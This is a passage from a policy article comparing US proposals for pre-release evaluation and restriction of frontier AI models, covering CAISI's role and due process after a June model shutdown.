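| Center for American Progress | Left to Congress | Left to Congress | The president | Temporary restriction | Disclosure, courts, possible override |
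| Anthropic's framework | Compulsory reports | Independent evaluators, later perhaps a government body | An agency, possibly only through a court | Remedies for listed violations | Fast court review |
| De Mooy | Public threshold for review | Classified tests with a deadline | Officials, by a published process | Five possible results | Written reasons, appeal, annual figures |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory | CAISI | The developer | No power to block | Published reports and audits |
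| Approval before release (Sexton) | Compulsory | CAISI or licensed verifiers | The reviewer | Unsafe models stay off the market | Open as far as practicable; no appeal specified |
| Company audits (Ball) | Auditors inside the company | Licensed private auditors | Auditors decide on certification, not release | Loss of certification | Left open |
| Expertise first (Leicht and Phillips-Robins) | Voluntary at first | Larger CAISI; open-weight tests | Left open | Mainly defensive measures | Left open |
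| Mostly refraining (Loesel) | Voluntary | CAISI | The developer | No new power | No restriction to review |

People with very different views on regulation drew similar conclusions from the events of June. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects drug-style approval for AI but says the improvised system may be worse, because drug regulators at least have to decide on technical grounds and give companies due process. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a Transformer article that favours more oversight, calls the shutdown the worst version of a licensing regime.

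Londoño, Sexton, the Atlantic Council and the Center for American Progress want Congress to replace improvised restrictions with a process set out in law. Anthropic asked for such a process on the night of the shutdown. OpenAI later urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules that include evaluation before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

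Support for CAISI is even broader. Sexton points out that the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, called for CAISI to get at least $100 million a year, the same figure as in the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI wants CAISI to lead the evaluations, whereas the White House chose the NSA. Loesel would also keep CAISI's tests, provided they stay voluntary.

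The camps still disagree about whether anyone should be able to block a launch. Sexton and Anthropic think someone should, OpenAI's June blueprint gives CAISI no such power, and Loesel expects any such power to grow. Congress could leave that dispute unsettled and still require a written CAISI finding, an expiry date and quick access to a judge whenever officials restrict a model under any existing law. Even supporters of government restraint might accept this, because it would limit officials without giving them a new power. In June, it would have required the Commerce Department to consult its own testers before sending the letter.
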